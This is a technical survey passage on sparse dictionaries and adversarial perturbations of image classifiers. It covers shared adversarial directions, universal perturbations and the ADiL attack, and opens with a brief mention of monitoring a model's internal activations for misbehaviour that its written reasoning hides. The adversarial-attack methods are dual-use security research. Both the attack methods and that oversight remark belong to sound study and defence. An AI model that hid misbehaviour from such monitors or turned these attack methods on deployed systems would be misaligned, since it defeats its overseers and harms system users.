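Large laboratories have moved away from the goal that made SAEs prominent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift at Google DeepMind in December 2025, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had produced the largest early dictionaries. The team had long aimed to decompose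 networks into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal, and investigating the causes of incidents.

Researchers still use SAEs despite both changes. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and introduces a version that averages over turns of a conversation, and the Qwen dictionaries date from the same year. But researchers no longer presume that SAEs will lead to a full account of a network, and they now weigh SAEs against probes and other tools for each task.

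Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, doubt that networks need decomposing at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that MLP neurons are sparse, easy to describe in a few words, and predictable.

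Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single job. Descriptions of neurons also need the same controls as descriptions of atoms. But neurons have the clear advantage of being part of the network, so they do not change when someone trains another dictionary. If the finding holds up, the case for SAEs on MLP layers becomes much weaker. The case would remain stronger for the residual stream, where the network applies no neuron-by-neuron function and there is no obvious reason to treat individual coordinates as the right units.

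## Testing whether adversarial perturbations share directions

To build an adversarial dictionary, the analyst replaces each activation $x$ in the model $x \approx Dz$ with a perturbation that fools a classifier on one input.

| Activation dictionary | Adversarial dictionary |
|---|---|
| A data vector is a layer's activation for one input | A data vector is a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on one input |
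| An atom is a candidate feature | An atom is a candidate adversarial direction |
| The code gives the strength of each feature in that input | The code gives the mix of adversarial directions used on that input |
| Few features are active in any one input | Few directions are enough to fool the classifier on any one input |

A layer produces exactly one activation for a given input, but many perturbations can fool a network on that input. The perturbation included in the data depends on the attack algorithm, the size limit and the target class, so two attacks on the same network could lead to different dictionaries.

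The analogy is useful only if the perturbations of different inputs share directions. If 10,000 perturbations had nothing in common, a dictionary would need 10,000 atoms, and none of them would help describe the perturbation of a new image. The perturbations of a linear classifier always share directions, but researchers have had to measure whether those of deep networks do.

### The linear case

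A linear classifier gives class $i$ the score $w_i^\top x + b_i$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it picks class $y$ and an attacker wants class $k$ to catch up. Let $w = w_k - w_y$, and let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the score of $y$ exceeds that of $k$. The perturbation $\delta$ then has to satisfy $w^\top \delta \ge m$. Since $w^\top \delta$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, no perturbation shorter than $m/\|w\|$ can work, and the only one of exactly that length is

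$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a network that is approximately linear near the input. It takes $k$ to be the class with the second-highest score, but the smallest perturbation overall leads to the class with the smallest $m/\|w\|$, which is sometimes a different class.

The direction of $\delta$ depends only on the two classes, and the input determines which two they are and how long $\delta$ must be. With 10 classes there are 45 pairs, so all the smallest perturbations lie along 45 lines. They also span at most nine dimensions, because every difference $w_k - w_y$ equals $(w_k - w_1) - (w_y - w_1)$, a combination of the nine vectors $w_2 - w_1, \dots, w_{10} - w_1$. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) states the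 general rule that the directions for $L$ classes span $L - 1$ dimensions.

The following consequence for dictionary learning is an original derivation from this algebra, not a published result. Take three classes with weight vectors $(0, 0)$, $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and no offsets. The differences between them are $(0.6, 0)$, $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the smallest perturbations lie along the three atoms of the running example. The input $(1, -0.5)$ has scores of 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which puts it in the second class. The smallest perturbation that reaches the third class is $(0, 0.5)$, and the smallest that reaches the first is $(-1, 0)$, which is twice as long.

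Suppose the three pairs are equally common and the perturbations equally strong. An SVD of the stacked perturbations then returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, just as PCA did earlier. Only one of these directions belongs to a pair of classes. A sparse dictionary with three atoms gives each perturbation a single non-zero coefficient. The atom identifies the pair, and the coefficient's sign shows which of the two classes the input started in.

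With 10 classes, an SVD returns at most nine directions, all orthogonal, so it cannot give each of the 45 lines its own direction and will mostly return mixtures of them. A dictionary of 45 atoms can have one atom per line, which makes it overcomplete for data that occupy only nine dimensions. When each code has only one active atom, the independence condition for identifiability described earlier requires only that no two atoms lie along the same line. The lines are therefore recoverable in principle if the data contain enough perturbations for each pair of classes, but two classes that never border each other will contribute none.

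Other attacks on the same classifier give less tidy data. One gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss moves the input along

$$\sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$. This stays within the nine dimensions but mixes up to nine pairs, so the code is sparse only if the classifier considers few alternatives plausible. If the attacker instead limits the change to each pixel, the best perturbation for a pair is proportional to $\operatorname{sign}(w_k - w_y)$. There are still at most 45 lines, but taking signs can move them out of the nine-dimensional subspace. An SVD would then show a higher rank even though a 45-atom dictionary describes the data as well as before.

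Different linear classifiers can share these directions too. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that for every pair of classes, one direction is adversarial for all the training inputs in those classes, on every linear classifier that labels the training data correctly. Their definition allows a step of any length along the direction, so the perturbation need not be small. They also proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative. No such guarantee holds for classifiers in general. When a decision boundary bends, a direction that moves one input across it may move another input of the same class alongside it or away from it.

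### Low rank for one input and across inputs

A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each input, but the weights of that linear function change from region to region. The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains these weights, with one row per class. The formula for $\delta$ still applies approximately, with $w$ as the difference between two rows of $J(x)$. The perturbations that make the network classify two dog photographs as "cat" can differ because the photographs have different Jacobians.

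Liu and colleagues argue from this formula that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. Since $w$ is a combination of rows of $J(x)$, the perturbation lies in their span, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. The same holds for each gradient step of an iterative attack. This is correct, but each input has its own subspace, and the proof doesn't show that the subspaces of different inputs overlap. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes and typically takes images with 150,528 pixel values, so the subspaces of just 151 images could span the whole input space. Even for one image, an iterative attack computes a new Jacobian at every step, so the final perturbation may leave the subspace of the first step.

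In the same paper, the researchers also measured another kind of rank. They treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and examined how attacks changed its singular values, averaging over 1,000 images. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet models, and about 80% for a model trained to recognise birds. When the researchers rebuilt perturbations from the top 20% of their singular values, the perturbations' median length rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

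These results suggest that a typical perturbation, viewed as a picture, consists of relatively few row-and-column patterns, but they do not show that perturbations of different images share those patterns. For example, if each of 64 perturbations changes a different single pixel of an 8 × 8 image, each has rank one as a matrix, but together they span all 64 dimensions. If all 64 perturbations are instead the same diagonal line, they span only one dimension, although each has rank eight. A dictionary could exploit shared structure only in the second set, even though the per-image SVD would make the first set look more compressible.

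The paper's attack results do provide some evidence of shared directions. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a reference model's gradients for 9,000 ImageNet images, then restricted existing attacks to patterns that its decoder could produce. They tested the restricted attacks on different images and a different model. For HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label, the median perturbation needed to fool a vision transformer fell from 1.63 to between 1.07 and 1.12. The decoder must therefore have learned something that carries over between images and models.

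The decoder is a nonlinear network, so what carried over may not be a linear subspace. Liu and colleagues chose it over PCA partly because they expected a linear method to miss nonlinear patterns in the gradients. A dictionary also combines its atoms linearly, so the attack's success does not show that a dictionary would work. The decoder may also have helped mainly by producing smooth patterns, which many earlier attacks use without any learning.

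### Stacking the perturbations of many images

Researchers measure rank across inputs by putting the perturbations of many images into one matrix, with one column per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in their original study of universal perturbations. For each of a set of validation images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and scaled it to unit length. The singular values of the matrix fell quickly compared with those of a matrix of random unit vectors.

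They then drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the SVD. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled it on 10%, and an optimised universal perturbation on 85%. The 10% is a fair baseline, because picking a random vector from a random 100-dimensional subspace is equivalent to picking one from the whole space. The subspace must therefore capture something the images have in common.

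How much it captures is less clear. The added vectors had length 2,000. According to the same paper, the length of a typical image's smallest perturbation times the square root of the input dimension is about 20,000, so the smallest perturbation has a length of roughly 50. If the boundary near the image is flat, a vector of length 2,000 crosses it if its component along the image's smallest perturbation exceeds 50, or 2.5% of the vector's length. A fairly weak alignment is enough to fool the network, so the fooling rate does not measure whether a dictionary can meet the much stricter requirement of reconstructing most of each perturbation.

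In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) attacked 64 images separately, stacked the scaled perturbations into a matrix, and added only its top singular vector to each of the other images in the ImageNet validation set. The table compares this vector with a universal perturbation they built from the same 64 images using the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The column headings give the perturbation's length as a share of the average image's length.

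| Network | Source of the universal perturbation | 4% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Singular vector of gradients | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| VGG-16 | Singular vector of smallest perturbations | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | Singular vector of gradients | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| VGG-19 | Singular vector of smallest perturbations | 11% | 19% | 33% |
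| VGG-19 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Singular vector of gradients | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | Singular vector of smallest perturbations | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | Iterative algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

The singular vector does as well as the iterative algorithm when both use only 64 images, and using 1,024 images did not improve the singular vector's results. At a length of 4%, however, the fooling rates are about the same as the 10% that random noise of that relative size achieved on CaffeNet. The evidence for a shared direction comes from the longer perturbations, which fool the networks on fewer than 40% of images.

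Kamath and colleagues also prove a bound that shows how strong the sharing would have to be for one direction to suffice. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the scaled perturbations' total squared length that lies along the top direction. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $\sqrt\lambda$, moving along that direction by $1/\delta$ times the length of the longest individual perturbation gives a fooling rate of at least

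$$F - \frac{1 - \lambda}{1 - \delta^2},$$

where $F$ is the fooling rate of the individual attacks. The proof allows the sign of the step to differ between inputs.

The bound is useful when $\lambda$ is close to 1, but a classifier with many classes can have a small $\lambda$ even when its perturbations share directions perfectly. Suppose a linear classifier has 10 weight vectors that are all equally far apart, and all 45 pairs are equally common. The perturbations then span nine dimensions, each with one ninth of the total squared length, so $\lambda \approx 0.11$ and the bound never exceeds 11%. A dictionary therefore doesn't need one dominant singular vector, only a modest number of directions that recur, even if no single one accounts for many images.

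*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* uses the Jacobian of a hidden layer to look for a common direction. It searches for the one input direction that changes the layer most, summed over a batch of images. With as few as 16 images, this method produced a perturbation with a 56% fooling rate. The result shows that the network is sensitive to the same direction on many images. It does not show that attacks on single images use that direction, because the method does not use perturbations made for individual images. Layers with larger singular values did not necessarily give higher fooling rates, which is a reason not to rank candidate directions by singular value alone.

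### Directions along which the boundary curves

Studying the smallest perturbations may not reveal the most widely shared directions. In their 2017 follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli's team first assumed that the decision boundary is flat near each image. Under this assumption, if all the smallest perturbations have length one and lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a single perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{m}$ fools the classifier on most images, provided its sign can be chosen for each image. But in deep networks, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the flat model gives lengths too large to explain the small universal perturbations that researchers find.

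They therefore looked at curvature. If the boundary bends towards the image along some direction, a perturbation in that direction reaches the boundary sooner than the flat model predicts. For LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, they computed the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images and took the directions with the highest average curvature. Random vectors from the span of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The iterative algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of smallest perturbations did worse.

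Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this curvature along the boundary, at right angles to each image's smallest perturbation. A dictionary fitted to smallest perturbations could therefore reconstruct its data well and still miss the directions that work on the most images. Universal perturbations, or perturbations from an attack that takes longer steps, may contain more of these curved directions. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another network also overlapped much more than random subspaces would, so the directions shared across images are partly shared across networks too.

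### When success in a small subspace shows nothing special

Attackers often succeed while changing an image only within a small subspace, but this does not necessarily mean that adversarial perturbations share directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) explains when such attacks work. A subspace is useful to an attacker if, for most inputs, the gradient of the classifier's output has a substantial component inside it. The paper's lower bound on the fooling rate increases with the size of that component and with the share of inputs that lie close to the decision boundary.

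A random subspace can meet this condition if it is large enough. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space contains about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length. The paper cites an earlier attack on ImageNet that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98% of the time. A subspace of that size contains about a tenth of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation roughly 10 times as long as the smallest one. That may still be hard to notice, since the smallest perturbations are tiny.

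Success in a random subspace therefore does not show whether inputs share directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) draws a new random subspace for every input, so its experiments measure how vulnerable each input is on its own.

Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse subspaces that do depend on sharing, spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. Let $s_k$ be the sum of the top $k$ eigenvalues, which is at most 1. The proportion of inputs with less than a fraction $\alpha$ of their gradient's length in the subspace is at most $(1 - s_k)/(1 - \alpha^2)$. For example, if $s_k = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, at least about 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace.

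In their experiments, the largest eigenvalue was far above the rest, and the fooling rate rose quickly as the perturbation along its eigenvector grew. But the experiments used only two-class problems, such as telling the digit 0 from the digit 8. A linear classifier with two classes has a single adversarial direction, so the linear formula already predicts one dominant eigenvalue. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a network with many classes has a manageable number of shared directions.

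### What sharing costs an attacker

A more direct test of the linear picture is to replace every image's Jacobian with one matrix and see how much weaker the attack becomes. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They removed a network's activation functions and replaced its max-pooling with average-pooling, which left a single linear map from pixels to class scores. They used the map's rows to compute one perturbation per class, pointing away from that class and towards the average of the others, and added it to every image in the class.

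They started with an attack that used the network's own linear approximation around each image and picked the nearest class. They then changed it in two steps, first replacing the nearest class with the average of all other classes, then replacing the separate approximations with the common map. The table gives the success rates, which show how much each step weakens the attack.

| Data set | Own approximation, nearest class | Own approximation, average class | Common map, average class |
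|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.5% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.9% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 46.0% |

On ImageNet, attacks succeed almost as often without the choice of target class, but only half as often without the image's own Jacobian. On MNIST, using the common map does not reduce the success rate. The simplest linear dictionary, with one atom per class, therefore works well for digits but achieves only about half the successes for photographs. A learned dictionary could do better, since deleting the activation functions is a crude way to find a common map and each image could combine several atoms. The results at least set a baseline, because random perturbations had fooling rates of only 8% to 10%.

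Fooling rates also varied greatly between ImageNet classes. For VGG-16, they were below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. An average over all images can therefore hide classes whose perturbations share almost nothing with the common map.

### Sharing that comes from the architecture

Adversarial perturbations share some directions even when a network's weights are nearly random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, labelled each perturbation with the class of its source image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate so small that its weights stayed near their random starting values, the linear classifier fitted the training perturbations perfectly and classified the perturbations of test images well. A linear classifier could not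 fit the images themselves.

They prove this for a two-class, two-layer ReLU network with random weights, $f(x) = a^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. The gradient at $x$ is $W^\top D_x a$, where $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active hidden unit and a 0 for every inactive one. About half of the units are active for any input, so the gradient is the sum of about half of the terms in the fixed vector $W^\top a$, and its inner product with that vector is positive with high probability. In a wide network with many input dimensions, the angle between every gradient and $W^\top a$ is about 45°. The perturbations of all inputs thus share a direction that depends only on the random weights.

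This test therefore needs a random network as a control, just as tests of activation dictionaries do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet with a normal learning rate, the perturbations became harder to separate by class, although they remained easier to separate than the images. Some of the separability also comes from the attack, which uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label.

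Convolution, which applies the same filters at every position, is another source of shared directions. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, show that for a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions, the input directions with the greatest effect on the output are waves of a single frequency. The proof assumes that the filters wrap around the image's edges and move one pixel at a time. To see whether real networks are sensitive to such waves, they tested four architectures on ImageNet, adding the same wave to every image and changing pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 255.

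| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave, the same for all networks | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Best precomputed universal perturbation | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

A striped pattern whose frequency the researchers chose by trial and error had more than two thirds of the effect of an optimised universal perturbation on most of these networks. Changing single pixels had almost no effect. Fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, were mostly insensitive to striped patterns, which supports the explanation based on architecture. The striped patterns also failed as an attack on several convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

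These results partly support the case for an adversarial dictionary, because perturbations computed separately for each image by a one-step gradient attack were strongest at the same frequencies. But in networks trained on 32 × 32 pixel images, Tsuzuku and Sato counted hundreds of sensitive frequencies, whose waves are all at right angles to one another. Nine or even 45 dimensions are far too few to hold them. The waves also form a basis that requires no training, so a learned dictionary is informative about a particular network only if it describes the perturbations of new images more sparsely or more accurately than the waves do.

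### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network to classify perturbed inputs correctly, appears to greatly reduce how much perturbations share directions. Gupta and colleagues stacked the perturbations of MNIST test images into one matrix for an ordinary network and another for an adversarially trained one. The singular values fell quickly for the ordinary network and more slowly for the adversarially trained one. A random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the ordinary network on 36% of held-out images and the adversarially trained network on 1.7%.

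The researchers also tested how flat the boundaries between classes were by fitting a plane to points on each boundary. The fit was good (a predicted $R^2$ of at least 0.9) on 38 of 81 boundaries for the ordinary network and on none for the adversarially trained network. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the perturbations of adversarially trained networks have no shared direction.

The 1.7% only weakly supports that conclusion, because adversarial training makes a network hard to fool with any perturbation of that size, shared or not. The slower fall of the singular values is better evidence, since the researchers computed it from the perturbations. This slower fall rules out a subspace as small as the one for the ordinary network, but not a larger dictionary with sparse codes. In the linear example, for instance, 45 equally common lines gave nine equal singular values, with no fall until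 the tenth.

Zhang's team found an apparently opposite result on CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier separated the perturbations of an adversarially trained network by class substantially better than those of an ordinary one. The two studies used different data sets and attacks, but their findings could both be true of the same network. Suppose each perturbation has length one in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, with a component of 0.2 along a direction for its class and the rest spread randomly and evenly over all other directions. The class direction holds only 4% of the squared length, so the 10 class directions together explain little of the data. But the random part contributes only about 0.02 along any given direction, so a linear classifier that uses the class directions would almost never make a mistake.

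For such a network, a dictionary could recover the class directions and still leave 96% of each perturbation unexplained. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the class signal is stronger because adversarially trained networks fit their training data less closely, so the loss still depends heavily on the true label and the gradient carries more information about it.

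## Learning a dictionary of adversarial directions

One way to build an adversarial dictionary is to attack many inputs and then factor the resulting perturbations. *CIVA* (2026) does this for agents that rely on an internal model of the world learned from images. It attacks each frame of a recorded run separately, stacks the 12,288-entry perturbations, and keeps their top singular vectors. Later attacks search only over the coefficients of those vectors. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also starts from perturbations, but factors the changes they cause in a hidden layer. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which cannot handle negative numbers, so it first sets the negative entries to zero.

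A dictionary built this way depends on which perturbations the attack returns, because the attack computes one per image without accounting for whether other images could use the same direction. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021) instead learn the dictionary and the perturbations together in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*. They first called their method SCADA (Sparse Coding of ADversarial Attacks) and renamed it ADiL two months later.

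### An objective with nothing to reconstruct

Let $x_i$ be an image, $f$ the classifier, and $t_i$ a target class other than the one that $f$ currently predicts for $x_i$. ADiL writes the perturbation as $Dz_i$ and solves

$$\min_{D,\, z_1, \dots, z_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( H\big(f(x_i + Dz_i),\, t_i\big) + \lambda_1 \|z_i\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|Dz_i\|_2^2 \Big) \quad \text{subject to } \|d_j\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every atom } j .$$

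The cross-entropy $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class, an incorrect class, so $H$ falls as that probability rises. The L1 term makes the codes sparse, and the last term keeps the perturbations small.

In the ordinary objective, the first term measures how far $Dz_i$ is from a data vector. Here there is no such vector, because the perturbations aren't computed beforehand. Any combination of atoms that moves the image into the target class will do, so the algorithm can pick a perturbation for each image that reuses atoms from other images' perturbations.

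For the three-class linear classifier of the previous section, the smallest perturbation for the input $(1, -0.5)$ was $(0, 0.5)$, but 0.625 times the atom $(0.6, 0.8)$ reaches the same boundary and is only a quarter longer. With the right sign and a large enough coefficient, this one atom can change the label of every input to the classifier, whereas a dictionary that reconstructs the smallest perturbations needs three atoms, one per pair of classes. A high fooling rate therefore does not show that the atoms are the directions that separate pairs of classes.

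### Updating atoms and codes together

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $H$ with respect to the pixels, taken at the perturbed image, and let $r_i = g_i + 2\lambda_2 Dz_i$. With step size $\gamma$, each iteration computes

$$D \leftarrow \Pi\Big(D - \gamma \sum_i r_i z_i^\top\Big), \qquad z_i \leftarrow h_{\gamma\lambda_1}\big(z_i - \gamma D^\top r_i\big),$$

where both updates use the old values of $D$ and $z_i$. The operation $\Pi$ shortens any atom longer than one to length one, and $h$ is the soft-thresholding function from ISTA. The update for the codes is the ISTA update with $r_i$ in place of the reconstruction error $Dz - x$. Because $g_i$ comes from the classifier, each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the network for every training image.

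The algorithm starts with random atoms and every code at zero. At that point, a coefficient becomes non-zero only if $|d_j^\top g_i| > \lambda_1$. So with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the algorithm uses an atom on an image only if a small step along it changes the cross-entropy by more than 0.1 per unit length.

Ordinary dictionary learning alternates between updating the codes and the atoms because the problem is convex in each when the other is fixed. This convexity is lost when the objective contains a neural network, so Frecon and colleagues update both at once, using a line search to shorten the step until the objective decreases enough. They apply an existing convergence theorem to show that the algorithm's limit points are stationary points, but the theorem requires a smooth network, and their LeNet is not smooth. Even for a smooth network, the theorem does not guarantee that the dictionary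 is the best one or the only good one. For larger problems, they introduce a stochastic version, SADiL, which works on small batches of images and updates the atoms before the codes.

To attack a new image, ADiL keeps the dictionary fixed, updates only the code, and clips the result so that every pixel stays within its valid range. The attacker still needs the classifier's gradients, but the dictionary makes the search smaller. With eight atoms, the attacker chooses eight numbers instead of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

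### Few atoms and signed codes

ADiL's dictionary has far fewer atoms than the image has pixel values, so it is not overcomplete. Eight linearly independent atoms give every perturbation in their span exactly one code. The sparsity penalty therefore selects among different perturbations that would all fool the classifier, rather than among codes for the same perturbation as it would with an overcomplete dictionary.

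The cross-entropy and the size term depend on $D$ and $z_i$ only through the product $Dz_i$, so, as with activation dictionaries, only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the atoms from other sets of directions with the same span.

ADiL's coefficients can be negative, unlike those of most SAEs. Suppose a linear classifier separates two equally common classes. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) points out that perturbations along a single direction can fool it on every input, but a fixed vector fools it on only half, since it pushes the other half deeper into their own class. A one-atom dictionary with signed coefficients can fool the classifier on both classes. With non-negative coefficients, it would need a second atom pointing the opposite way.

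A universal perturbation is a dictionary with one atom whose coefficient is 1 for every image. *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint* extends this to a learned set of universal perturbations, from which the attacker chooses one for each input. This is analogous to k-means, which can be seen as dictionary learning where each input uses a single atom with its coefficient fixed at 1. ADiL is more general because it also rescales, reverses and mixes the atoms.

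### Eight atoms for LeNet

Frecon and colleagues first attacked a LeNet that classified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They learned eight atoms from 128 test images and evaluated the attack on 128 others. The target for each image was the class to which LeNet assigned the second-highest probability. On a laptop, training took about half a second per iteration, and attacking a new image took 1.5 seconds.

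One of their two printed examples pushes a picture of a frog toward "deer". Its code is

$$z = (0,\; 0.6269,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; -0.7819),$$

so the perturbation is 0.6269 times the second atom minus 0.7819 times the eighth. The L1 norm of the code is about 1.41. If the two atoms have length one and are perpendicular, the perturbation has a length of about 1.00. In the image, it adds red and removes green in the lower right, where the frog is.

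The other example targets "dog" and has the code $(0, 0.3351, -0.5497, 0.0210, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The second atom appears again with a positive sign, while the fourth contributes very little. The two attacks share one atom and differ in the rest, as they should with a useful dictionary.

Frecon and colleagues argue that such codes let a person understand the "semantic" used to fool the model. The description of the frog attack is accurate, but anyone could describe any perturbation this way by looking at it. A dictionary would explain more if the second atom had the same effect on many images, for example by making the network more likely to classify greenish animals as deer, but two examples cannot establish that. The atoms do have visible spatial patterns. In preliminary experiments, these patterns depended on both the network's architecture and the data set.

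The choice of target is another weak point. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls it naive to choose targets by the classifier's confidence, and proposes a rule that assumes networks are almost linear at medium scale. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, an attack using that rule succeeded on every input where AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, did, as well as on others, and ran five times faster. The linear example shows that the runner-up class may not have the nearest boundary. The input $(1.2, -1)$ has scores of 0, 0.72 and −0.08, so it belongs to the second class and the first class is the runner-up. But the boundary with the first class is 1.2 away, and the boundary with the third is only 1.0 away. A dictionary trained on runner-up targets may therefore contain directions that are not the easiest to exploit.

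### Choosing the penalties and the number of atoms

Frecon and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ from 0.001 to 1 and considered $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ with $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ a good compromise between fooling rate and size. (The frog and dog attacks used 0.1 for both.) A calculation for a two-class linear classifier shows what these settings do. Take one atom of length one, and suppose that each unit of movement along it improves the target's score by $a$ relative to the current class, which starts $m$ ahead. The best coefficient $z$ then satisfies

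$$\frac{a}{1 + e^{\,az - m}} = \lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 z .$$

With $a = m = 1$ and the recommended penalties, $z$ is about 3.1, although 1 is enough to reach the boundary. The perturbation is too long because cross-entropy keeps falling after the image changes class, as the classifier becomes more confident in the target. At the boundary, the left-hand side equals $a/2$. With the same penalties, if $a$ is below $2\lambda_1 = 0.2$, the algorithm therefore stops before reaching the boundary and the attack fails, even if the image is very close to the boundary.

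Lowering $\lambda_2$ raised the fooling rate and made the perturbations larger, as expected. Frecon and colleagues report that raising $\lambda_1$ had the same effect, which is surprising because a heavier L1 penalty can only reduce the L1 norm of the best code for a fixed dictionary. When the dictionary is also learned, a heavier penalty can only reduce the total L1 norm over all training images, provided the algorithm finds the best solution each time. The effect must therefore come from imperfect training or from how well the atoms suit new images. For instance, a heavier penalty might favour atoms that work on many images.

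Depending on the number of atoms, ADiL could in principle range from a universal attack to one tailored to each image. It is close to a universal attack with one atom, and can produce any perturbation with as many independent atoms as the image has pixel values. Frecon and colleagues attacked an undefended LeNet with five dictionary sizes as a baseline for an experiment on defences.

| Atoms | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
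|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 25.78% | 56.25% | 60.15% | 46.09% | 57.81% |

Going from two atoms to five more than doubles the fooling rate, and after that there is no clear gain. A few directions thus account for most of the fooling on this small network. The rate falls by 14 points at 15 atoms, although a 15-atom dictionary can contain any 10-atom one, so the best 15-atom dictionary cannot have a worse training objective than the best 10-atom one. Training may have ended at a poor stationary point, or the drop could be due to chance, since the rates are based on counts out of 128 images. Repeated runs would distinguish between these explanations.

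### The comparison with other attacks on ResNet-18

The June 2021 slides extend the test to ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the fooling rate and the average size of the perturbation relative to the image. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within a size limit after each one. DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack) look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on a single image.

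| Attack | CIFAR-10 fooling rate | CIFAR-10 relative size | ImageNet fooling rate | ImageNet relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.69% | 0.0091 | 22.66% | 0.00054 |
| DeepFool | 74.22% | 0.0056 | 17.19% | 0.00022 |
| C&W | 74.22% | 0.032 | 3.91% | 0.00025 |
| ADiL | 90.63% | 0.071 | 38.28% | 0.0458 |
| Universal perturbation | 77.34% | 0.747 | 100% | 1.52 |

On CIFAR-10, ADiL fooled the network most often, but the relative size of its perturbations was almost eight times that of PGD's. On ImageNet, it was about 85 times that of PGD's. Any gradient attack fools a network more often with larger perturbations, so the table does not show which method would have the higher fooling rate at the same size. The strongest result in the table is that ADiL fooled the network more often than the universal perturbation on CIFAR-10 while using smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the universal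 perturbation was larger than the image itself, so it largely replaced the picture and a fooling rate of 100% means little.

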